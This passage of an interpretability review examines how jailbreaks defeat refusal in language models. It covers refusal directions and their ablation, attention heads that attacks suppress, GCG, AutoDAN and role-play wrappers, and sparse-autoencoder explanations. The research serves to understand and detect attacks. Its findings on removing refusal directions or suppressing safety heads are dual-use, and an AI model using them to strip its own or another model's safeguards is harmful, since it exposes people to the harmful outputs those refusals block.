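The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third restores the usual value for compliance, and the last adds a chosen amount of refusal. At $\alpha = 0$ the projection equals the compliance average (21 in the example), and at $\alpha = 1$ it equals the refusal average (26). "Affine" in the title means a linear function plus a constant, which here is the compliance average.

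Marshall and colleagues compared ordinary ablation of the refusal direction with a corrected version on ten models. The results differed most clearly in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, where ordinary ablation produced nonsense and the corrected version produced coherent text. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases would have counted the nonsense as a success. The network has no softmax attention, yet a direction controls its refusals, so finding such a direction in a transformer isn't by itself evidence that attention weights matter.

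The method also tests whether the projection onto the direction alone determines refusal. If it did, the model would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often when both were set to the same $\alpha$. On Llama 3 8B the two rates came close, but they matched best at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, outside the range of the averages. In some other models, no steering method gave full control. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be imperfect or that the intervention doesn't fully erase the information. Either way, a jailbroken request with the same projection as a harmless one may still differ from it in ways that affect refusal.

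### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether other directions control refusal as well. They looked for a set of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination with non-negative coefficients works too:

$$\left\{ \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\}$$

This region, excluding the zero vector, is a cone. In two dimensions it is a quarter of a plane. The coefficients can't be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would promote compliance. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly, though this effect was weaker in larger Qwen models than in small ones.

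Perpendicular directions may still be parts of one mechanism. Ablating one does not immediately change the projection on the other, but later layers are nonlinear and may then change it. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating either of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the activations align with the other at any layer, and vice versa. Several directions passed this test and still controlled refusal much better than random ones, although each new one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together removed more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different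 layers gave no such improvement.

These directions can control refusal, but it is less clear that ordinary jailbreaks use them. The search optimized each direction for its effect on the output, the same approach that gave Makelov and colleagues a misleading direction in GPT-2. To test whether a prompt could influence the new directions, Wollschläger and colleagues trained GCG suffixes that were rewarded for suppressing one of them. The suffixes did so and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that text can suppress the direction, but finding out whether jailbreaks normally do would require measuring it in suffixes optimized only for a harmful reply. The researchers also note that optimizing all the directions on the same target replies may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

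In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, requests that lack necessary information, and requests for things a model can't do. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, though some pairs were close to perpendicular.

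Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse, and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For instance, those from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, and those from safety datasets led to warnings about harm or illegality.

Ablation separated them more clearly. Joad and colleagues measured how many refusals from a pool covering all the categories turned into non-refusals:

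| Direction computed from | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general safety dataset | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| A mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture's success suggests that the categories share a large common component, and that one direction can work across many of them if it is estimated from varied enough prompts. The low figures for single categories are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left many other refusals in place, which doesn't fit well with a figure of 1.8% on a pool where safety categories are well represented. They estimated each direction from only 32 prompts of each kind, so noise may explain some of the poor transfer.

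Other evidence favours a single direction. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that the refusal direction is much the same across 14 languages. However, a direction can evidently apply across languages and still miss some of the reasons for refusing.

The number of refusal directions matters because measuring along one can miss a change in another. A jailbreak might suppress an independent direction and leave the difference of means intact. Restoring the difference-of-means direction would then do little, even though the jailbreak worked by suppressing a refusal signal. Researchers who get a negative result from a restoration test should therefore try a larger subspace before ruling out suppression of a refusal signal as the explanation.

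### Harmfulness and refusal

The difference of means compares harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so it can't separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

They compared the model's activations on these cases with its average activations on refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful ones, so activations there grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, just before the reply, the same requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones, so activations grouped instead by whether the model was about to refuse.

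This gives two directions, one for harmfulness from the end of the instruction and one for refusal from the end of the template. Adding either makes the model refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary steering test can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

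Jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, but some left the harmfulness signal high. A detector based on the harmfulness signal identified 75% of successful persuasion-style jailbreaks on Qwen2, whereas Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, identified 17.8%. In the jailbreaks identified by the harmfulness-based detector, the model complied even though it still contained information that the request was harmful.

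This is a problem for the idea that a jailbreak makes the model overlook the harm, but attention may still be involved. Only attention heads can carry the harmfulness signal from the instruction to the template tokens. The signal may fail to arrive because the heads there attend to other text, or it may arrive but the feed-forward blocks there may no longer turn it into refusal. Measuring harmfulness and refusal at both the instruction and the template tokens, in the same prompts, would help distinguish these cases. The role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues suggests that the signal is lost between the request and the reply.

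Other attacks may weaken both the harmfulness and refusal signals. *HARC* (2026), which describes a training method that ties the two directions together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its reply. It is unclear whether the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied weakens one signal or both, because they measured alignment with one direction at the last token and didn't separate harmfulness from refusal.

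### Probes that fail on new attacks

If all jailbreaks worked by weakening the same signal, a detector trained on some of them should also work on the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models and trained probes to predict, from the activations at the last prompt token, which ones would succeed. Some probes were linear, which limited them to a single direction, and others were small neural networks.

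On new attempts with familiar attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then retrained the probes, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful methods and testing on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. It was consistently higher only for the Mistral model, which had no specific safety training. Nonlinear probes did about as poorly as linear ones on the methods left out of training.

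Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but there is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Success rates varied greatly between attack methods. On the Mistral model, the best method succeeded more than 90% of the time and the median method 26%. A probe could therefore predict well by identifying the attack method and associating it with its success rate, without detecting anything that causes compliance. Such a probe would have no basis for predicting whether an unfamiliar method would work, and it would do worse than chance if the new method resembled an unsuccessful one. Testing probes on equal numbers of successes and failures from each method would rule out this explanation.

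Some of the tests must also have been small, because the best method on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on 14% of 300 requests, or about 42. The researchers caution that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

They also used the probes to shift the models' activations. Shifts based on the nonlinear probes changed compliance more than shifts along a linear probe's direction, with little loss on a general knowledge test. They take this as evidence that models encode the relevant features nonlinearly. However, the linear intervention moved every activation by the same fixed amount, while the nonlinear one adjusted each activation until the probe's output approached a target. Marshall and colleagues showed that even along a single direction, setting a value gives better control than adding a fixed amount. A fairer comparison would use a linear intervention that also adjusts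 activations towards a target.

### Directions that jailbreaks share

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each type of jailbreak, they measured residual stream activations at the end of the instruction, on the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. They subtracted the activations without the jailbreak from those with it, and averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector".

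In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. They were much less similar to a vector for translating the request into Italian, which doesn't jailbreak these models. Most of the jailbreak vectors also pointed away from a harmfulness direction computed from matched harmful and harmless questions.

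Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. They also tried the jailbreak vectors with the harmfulness direction projected out. The table gives the average share of attacks that still succeeded, from a starting point of 100%:

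| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness projected out | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

This comes close to the restoration test, because the intervention reverses an average effect of jailbreaks without changing the prompt. Even a vector from GCG suffixes worked against readable jailbreaks. The random-vector control is essential because disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction stopped between 20% and 43% of the attacks, sometimes by making the answer irrelevant. Without it, researchers could easily have credited part of this effect to a specific mechanism.

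Projecting out the harmfulness direction made the vectors much less effective in every model here except MPT 7B. This direction seems to account for much of what the vectors reverse in the other four models, but not all of it. Without it, the vectors still stopped 42% to 70% of attacks on those models, more than random vectors did. Ball and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks that most reduced alignment with the harmfulness direction were not the ones that succeeded most often.

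Their harmfulness direction may also include refusal, because they computed it at the end of the instruction, where, as they point out, activations may already encode the decision to refuse. When they averaged over all the tokens of the instruction instead, the reduction was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. That fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks suppress refusal more than harmfulness.

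The intervention was also stronger than an exact restoration would be. Ball and colleagues gave all the vectors the same length and subtracted them at every token, so the change didn't match how far each jailbreak had shifted each prompt. The intervention sometimes damaged the model. Even Qwen, which had the cleanest results, lost 16 percentage points on a general knowledge test.

Joad and colleagues' results make the transfer between jailbreaks less surprising. If very different directions can all push a model towards refusal, then subtracting any vector that opposes refusal should stop many kinds of attack. The fact that one vector stops several jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that they work the same way. Some could weaken refusal through attention and others through feed-forward blocks, and subtracting the same vector later in the model could counteract them all.

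This may also explain how Ball's and Kirch's groups can both be right. Ball and colleagues averaged the changes in activations between a plain request and its jailbroken version, which brings out what the attacks have in common. Kirch and colleagues tried to predict which attempts succeed, which depends on how jailbreak prompts differ. All the attacks might push activations in roughly the same direction, while the details that determine whether an attempt succeeds vary by method.

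Those details also vary between models, even models with the same training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used 75 base models with a billion parameters each, covering 25 pretraining datasets with three random seeds per dataset. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

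Failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and 0.779 when the data also differed. The same attack template, out of 91, was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Chang and colleagues didn't study attention in these comparisons, and models with similar failure rates may fail through different mechanisms. But if a second pretraining run on the same data can change which jailbreaks work, researchers need to repeat the Qwen 1.8B analysis on several independently trained models before treating its eight heads as typical.

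## Tracing jailbreaks through heads and features

Arditi and colleagues found eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that write less along the refusal direction when an adversarial suffix is present, but they only observed those heads. Several studies from 2026 look for heads or features that respond differently to a jailbreak, change them during a run, and check whether the model refuses.

### Heads that attacks suppress

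*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, by Yin, Han and Li, sorts the attention heads of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B by their response to three kinds of prompt: ordinary instructions, harmful requests that the model refuses, and jailbroken versions of those requests that succeed. The researchers derive a direction for each earlier head by working backwards from a refusal direction in a middle layer through the head's value and output matrices. They then score the head on a prompt by projecting its output at the end of the instruction onto that direction, so a high score should mean that the head promotes refusal.

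A head counts as sensitive to harm if its scores on harmful and ordinary prompts overlap by less than half. Some of these heads are stable, meaning they score about the same under attack. The paper calls heads whose scores fall "adversarially compromised" and heads whose scores rise "safety-aligned". Of the 416 heads analyzed in Llama 3, 80 were stable, 21 were compromised and 17 were safety-aligned. The last two counts depend heavily on the cutoff. They are 7 and 8 with a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 45 and 51 with a cutoff of 0.6. Most of the compromised heads are in the first four layers, and the safety-aligned ones are mainly in the middle layers.

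The backward calculation ignores feed-forward blocks, as the researchers acknowledge. The published algorithm also omits the residual stream's direct route from one layer to the next. So for a head in the first few layers, the calculation gives only a rough estimate of which part of the head's output promotes refusal.

The intervention is more informative. On plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak text, Yin and colleagues pushed the output of each suppressed head against its direction. Attack success started near 0% and rose to these levels:

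| Model | Suppressed heads | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 83.7% | 10.2% |

Eight heads were enough to reach success rates of 95.0% and 81.6%. In Llama 3 70B, eight heads raised the success rate only from about 6% to 7%, and it took about 40 to reach 97%.

The researchers conclude that suppressing these heads is enough to produce compliance, but they don't claim that real attacks work only this way. Even the claim of sufficiency needs some care, because they chose the strength of the push after weaker ones had little effect and didn't match it to the drop an attack causes. Copying the heads' outputs from a real attack into the plain run would test whether that drop is large enough.

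The random heads are also a weak control. Only 118 of the 416 heads in Llama 3 are sensitive to harm, so a random group consists mostly of heads that have little to do with harm. Pushing 21 of the 80 stable heads instead would be a harder test. To show that attacks depend on suppressing heads, researchers would have to restore the suppressed heads' normal outputs during a successful jailbreak and see whether refusal returns.

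Suppressing attention heads may also impair the model's understanding of the request. In one published example, the user asked how to evade a screening tool, and the model, with four heads suppressed, began to explain how to use the tool. It may not have refused because it missed the part of the request that it would otherwise have objected to.

The analysis included only attacks that turned a refusal into compliance, which were 176 of about 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 (1.8%) and 378 of about 10,000 on Llama 2 (3.8%). The discarded attempts probably include thousands of failures, which would make a useful comparison. If failed attacks suppress the same heads just as much, the suppression can't explain why other attacks succeed.

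### Lost attention or opposing text

Yin and colleagues also divided each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. Token $k$ contributes

$$z_k = \alpha_k \cdot \frac{p_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on the token, $p_k$ is the projection of its value vector on the head's direction, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on ordinary instructions. Unlike a heat-map, this measure includes what the head copies and has a sign.

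In the successful attacks, the words of the original request contributed almost nothing to either group of heads (medians within 0.15 of zero). The added text contributed about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and about +1.5 to the strengthened ones. The researchers conclude that the added text suppresses the first group without erasing the model's representation of harm.

This doesn't rule out the possibility that the attack reduces attention to the request. The paper gives figures only for attacked prompts, not for the same request on its own, so a contribution near zero could have been large without the attack.

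Subtracting $\mu$ can also make a token that adds nothing to the head's output look as if it opposed refusal. An attention sink with a value vector of zero gets a contribution of $-\alpha_k\mu/\sigma$, which is negative when the head's average score is positive.

A hypothetical head with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$ shows how much this matters, assuming tokens outside the request and the added text contribute zero.

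| | Request | Added text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.60 × (4.4 − 2) = 1.44 | | 1.44 |
| Attack that opposes refusal | 0.60 × (2.2 − 2) = 0.12 | 0.30 × (−3 − 2) = −1.50 | −1.38 |
| Attack that absorbs attention | 0.05 × (4.4 − 2) = 0.12 | 0.75 × (0 − 2) = −1.50 | −1.38 |

The attribution is identical in the second and third rows. In the second row, the head attends to the request as much as before, but the added text pushes against refusal and has changed the request's vectors. In the third row, the added text is a pure sink, and the only change is that attention to the request has fallen from 0.60 to 0.05.

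For some heads, the same data could show whether the suppression comes from the attention weights. In the first layer, a token's value vector doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. If the attack doesn't change the request's wording, any fall in the request's contribution through a first-layer head must therefore come from the attention weights. For an adversarial suffix, this holds in every layer because the suffix comes after the request. Computing $z_k$ on the plain requests as well would show how much of the suppression comes from reduced attention.

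### Signs of harm that survive an attack

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* also claims that the middle layers still carry a harm signal when a jailbreak succeeds. The average size of the heads' refusal-related activity in those layers was 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activity by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3.

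However, this average ignores the sign, so heads that attacks made strongly positive and heads they made strongly negative both count towards the surviving signal. The researchers' detector gives better evidence because it averages the highest signed scores among harm-sensitive heads. On a large set of adversarial prompts, Gemma 2B's own refusals separated harmful from harmless prompts with an F1 score of 0.27, while the detector reached 0.98. The gain was small for Llama 2 7B, from 0.58 to 0.65.

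In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where refusals form inside the model. For 40 pairs of similar questions, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake, they copied the model's internal states from the harmful question into the harmless one. Refusal appeared most reliably when they copied middle-layer states from just after the harmful word. Copying states from the last position had a weaker effect.

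A suffix comes after those earlier states, so it cannot alter them. It is less clear whether they survive a wrapper, since the patching used plain questions. For jailbreaks, Hu, Wang and colleagues rely on a detector trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. Across three models, it caught 85% to 97% of GCG prompts and at least 98.8% of AutoDAN prompts. However, it may be detecting a harmful topic rather than a refusal that the model has begun to form.

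### Restoring refusal at the start of the reply

In the role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues, most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the request tokens but not at the template tokens just before the reply. To test whether this loss matters, the researchers left the role-play prompt in place and added the missing average difference back to the template tokens, which they call repair. With the best settings, the model again refused every request that the role-play prompt had stopped it from refusing. In the reverse test, they removed the harm-related component from the same positions in plain harmful requests, which eliminated up to 96.8% of the refusals.

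These results are best cases, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths and measured the effects on the same requests they had used to compute the directions. They describe this part as exploratory.

The tests fit the idea that a model can recognize harm and still fail to refuse. But the repair vector, like the refusal direction, probably mixes a judgement about harm with a tendency to refuse, so we can't tell from its success which of the two the wrapper weakened.

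A more controlled experiment divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and instructions about the task and the output. The scenario and the instructions had larger effects together than separately. Chowdhury and colleagues traced these effects in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the outputs of selected components at the template tokens with their outputs on the same prompt minus one part. They chose the components on one set of requests and tested them on another:

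| Part of the wrapper | Components replaced | Change in harmful compliance | Reverse replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Three heads | −56.2 points | +20.5 points |
| Instructions | Three heads | −29.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Instructions | One feed-forward block | −33.3 points | |

Random groups of heads didn't reproduce these reductions. The scenario's effect on compliance therefore depends heavily on those three heads' outputs, but putting the same outputs into a prompt without the scenario produces much less compliance. For the instructions, the heads' outputs have almost no effect on their own. Testing in only one direction would have been misleading about both the scenario and the instructions.

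The replacement covers each head's whole output, so it doesn't show whether the scenario changed where the heads attend or what they copy. It is also unclear what the heads do. The researchers suspected that the scenario heads distinguish acting something out from analyzing it. When they moved the heads' outputs from prompts asking the model to carry out an activity into prompts asking it to analyze that activity, harmful compliance fell by 44 to 59 points. But moving outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed compliance, so the heads respond to wording too.

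Attempts to connect the components into a chain also failed. For the instructions, replacing the feed-forward block and the heads together lowered compliance by 53.1 points in a smaller test, compared with 40.6 for the block alone and 34.4 for the heads alone. Their effects overlap, yet holding the heads at their original values left the block's effect unchanged. Researchers can evidently control compliance reliably well before they can explain how these components produce it.

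The edit's side effects are another reason for caution. When the researchers shifted the template tokens towards their average state when the scenario is absent, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. At least in Gemma, the edit mostly makes the model refuse more, whatever the request.

### A small set of changes for one prompt

All of these results are averages over many prompts, but different jailbreaks may succeed for different reasons. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) try to explain each successful jailbreak separately in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Their method, LOCA, searches for a small set of internal changes that makes the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt.

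LOCA works on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild residual stream vectors from a large collection of directions while using only a few at a time. Researchers label a direction by looking at the text that activates it most. For each token $i$ in the jailbreak prompt and each feature direction $v$, LOCA estimates the effect of resetting that feature to its value in the plain, refused request:

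$$d(i, v) = (g_i \cdot v)\,\big((x^{\text{plain}}_i - x^{\text{jailbreak}}_i) \cdot v\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient, at token $i$, of the gap between the model's first-word probabilities on the two prompts. If raising a feature by one unit narrows the gap by 0.5, and the plain request has 1.5 more units of that feature, the estimate is −0.75. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, reruns the model, recalculates all the estimates and repeats.

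In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, Qwen3 8B ten and Gemma 2 2B twelve, in deeper layers. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. They average the gradient over all tokens and choose all the features at once. Kumar and Ahuja show that LOCA also gets worse when they remove either its token-by-token estimates or its repeated recalculation. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, because their designers wanted to find features that influence refusal in general, not the shortest list for one prompt.

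In early layers, LOCA made most of its changes at tokens in the user's message. In middle layers, the changes shifted towards the template tokens, with some at punctuation in the message. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness can be read at the end of the instruction and refusal just before the reply. Only attention heads can move information between those positions, so they must contribute to the effect. But LOCA edits the residual stream and doesn't identify which heads are involved.

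The search may not find the shortest list of changes, because it picks the best single change at each step. With more than 100,000 features and several hundred tokens, each step has tens of millions of possible changes, and some may restore refusal through a mechanism the jailbreak didn't affect. Researchers could check this by running the same search on a long harmless prompt, again copying values from a refused harmful request. If six changes make the model refuse that prompt too, needing only six for a jailbreak is weak evidence about why the jailbreak worked.

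An unexpected result points to the same problem. The plain request and the jailbreak have different lengths, so LOCA stretches the plain request until each jailbreak token has a partner. Pairing the message's tokens at random worked just as well. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens of a harmful request carry similar safety-related information. If so, the method can show where in the jailbreak a change has an effect, but the plain request is mainly a general source of "refusable" values.

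The main measure of success is also crude, because a reply counts as a refusal if its first word matches the first word of the plain refusal. In 10% of the successful jailbreaks of Llama, the jailbroken reply already began with the same word as the plain refusal, for instance because the model opened with a refusal and then complied. The researchers therefore had a classifier judge full replies for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA still did better than the other methods.

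In Kumar and Ahuja's case study, the jailbreak was a role-play frame that supposedly put the model in a privileged mode for software developers. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to requests for computer code. They infer that the frame suppressed a sign of harm and made the request resemble harmless programming.

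That explanation is plausible, but the same search in an early layer gave a more confusing result. Refusal returned only after five changes, the last of which strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misread that feature. The intervention shows that the change affects refusal, but the explanation of why depends on feature labels that may be wrong.

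### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Most jailbreaks change both the content and the length of a prompt. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies one that mainly changes the position of a short phrase inviting the model to continue. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B usually refuse when the phrase is in one position and comply much more often when it is in another. The added words are the same in both cases, so simple dilution is unlikely to explain the difference.

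The researchers used path patching to find the most influential heads, then set each head's output to zero. They call a head a "safety head" if this made the attack succeed more often, and a "continuation head" if it made the attack succeed less often. Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. In Llama 2, multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five reduced attack success from 16% to 4% on one set of requests and from 58% to 16% on another.

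Two details weaken the evidence. The paper describes a patch that copies activations from the jailbreak into the refused prompt, but a head with no effect would then get the highest score. The description probably reverses the direction of the patch, though the later tests on the heads don't depend on it. The replies were also only 32 tokens long, which is very short for judging whether a model gave real help.

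Asking a model to classify requests as harmful or harmless helps distinguish recognizing harm from refusing. Removing the safety heads lowered Llama 2's detection rate from 89.0% to 51.5%, so those heads help it recognize harm. Removing Qwen2.5's safety heads made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold lowered detection from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues interpret this drop as refusal interfering with the classification. Heads identified as safety heads by their effect on one attack can therefore have different functions in different models.

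Continuation and refusal also appear as separate quantities in work by He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, which compares seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. They identified one head that mainly raises the scores of refusal words and another that mainly raises the scores of agreeable openings. For Llama 2 7B, where 1 is the refusal head's normal activity on harmful requests and the agreement head's on harmless ones, their results include:

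| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

He et al. conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components, but their figures are more varied. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at its usual level, while AutoDAN lowered it somewhat and hardly affected the agreement head.

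The paper also reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the heads' activity and how harmless a jailbreak is rated by a probe trained on the residual stream. Some correlation is expected, because the heads write into the same stream that the probe reads. The researchers didn't change the heads' outputs, so the study doesn't show that either head determines whether an attack succeeds.

It does examine what happens after the first word of the reply, which most of the other work leaves out. Some prompts led the model to refuse and then answer anyway. In one AutoDAN case of this kind, the refusal head was active at the start of the reply and faded as the reply went on. No measurement of attention or anything else at the end of the prompt can fully explain this kind of jailbreak.

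### Attribution graphs hold attention fixed

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace a single reply in more detail, showing which features were active, how strongly each affected later features, and how they led to the next word. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used them on a jailbreak that hides a dangerous word in a puzzle.

A follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, compares that successful jailbreak with a variant that the model refused. Both versions ask how to *detect* a bomb. When the researchers strongly suppressed a group of refusal features, the model instead began to correctly identify the topic as bomb detection, which it doesn't normally refuse to discuss. They conclude that this refusal had a different cause from those in their earlier examples. A refusal may therefore need its own explanation before anyone can say how a jailbreak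 prevents it.

The graphs hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the run. This makes the effect of one feature on another much easier to calculate, but a graph can then show only what a head carried from the request, not why the head attended there. If a jailbreak works by redirecting attention, the graph uses the redirected weights but leaves out what redirected them.

Later work at Anthropic addresses this by breaking down the attention scores themselves. If the vector at the attending position is a sum of features $f_a$, and the vector at the earlier position is a sum of features $g_b$, the score before scaling is

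$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K g_b)$$

Each term in the attention score belongs to one pair of features. For a jailbreak, the terms could show whether a lower score on the request comes from a change at the attending template token or at the request itself. The softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the attended tokens, so a full explanation of the request's weight would also have to cover the scores of the added text.

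### Models that reason before answering

None of the head-level results above comes from a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chowdhury and colleagues included a model that can do this, Qwen3 14B, but turned its reasoning off for their main experiments. They cite another role-play study in which models complied even though their written reasoning acknowledged the risk.

In such cases the model has described the harm in its reasoning, so it can't have overlooked it. The refusal might still fail to carry over from the reasoning to the answer. Testing this would require patching at the end of the reasoning as well as at the end of the prompt. Attention weights on the original request would be even harder to interpret there, because attention is also spread over hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens, which may restate the request.

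### The same model, different heads

Evidence across attacks and methods consistently shows that information about harm often remains inside a model while it complies. The detectors pick up this information under GCG and AutoDAN, and it appears at the request tokens in the role-play experiments.

There is less agreement about which heads matter. Three of the studies examined Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and each found its main heads in a different part of the model:

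| Study | What the method looks for | Where it found heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Influence on a refusal direction in a middle layer | Suppressed heads mostly in the first four layers |
| Deng and colleagues | Effect of a head on the model's next-word probabilities | Middle and late layers |
| He and colleagues | Direct effect of a head on the scores of particular words | Late layers |

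Much of this difference probably comes from the methods. The first analysis stopped at the middle layer where its refusal direction lies, so it couldn't have found a late head. The last analysis measures only what a head adds directly to the scores of words, so it would miss an early head that works through later components. An attack could change the late heads by suppressing early ones, and all three analyses would then be describing stages of one process. Nobody has tested this by restoring the early heads during an attack and measuring the late ones.

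Results also depend on the type of attack, even when the method stays the same. He and colleagues found that a nested fiction almost completely suppressed a refusal head that GCG did not affect. Chowdhury and colleagues found different components for two parts of the same wrapper. Pooling attacks, as Yin and colleagues did with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot prompts, can hide such differences.

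The model may matter too. Arditi and colleagues saw a suffix suppress the main refusal heads in Qwen 1.8B. That differs from the unchanged refusal head in Llama 2, but they also chose their heads differently. To separate these influences, researchers would need to apply several methods to the same model and requests, using both successful and failed versions of each attack.
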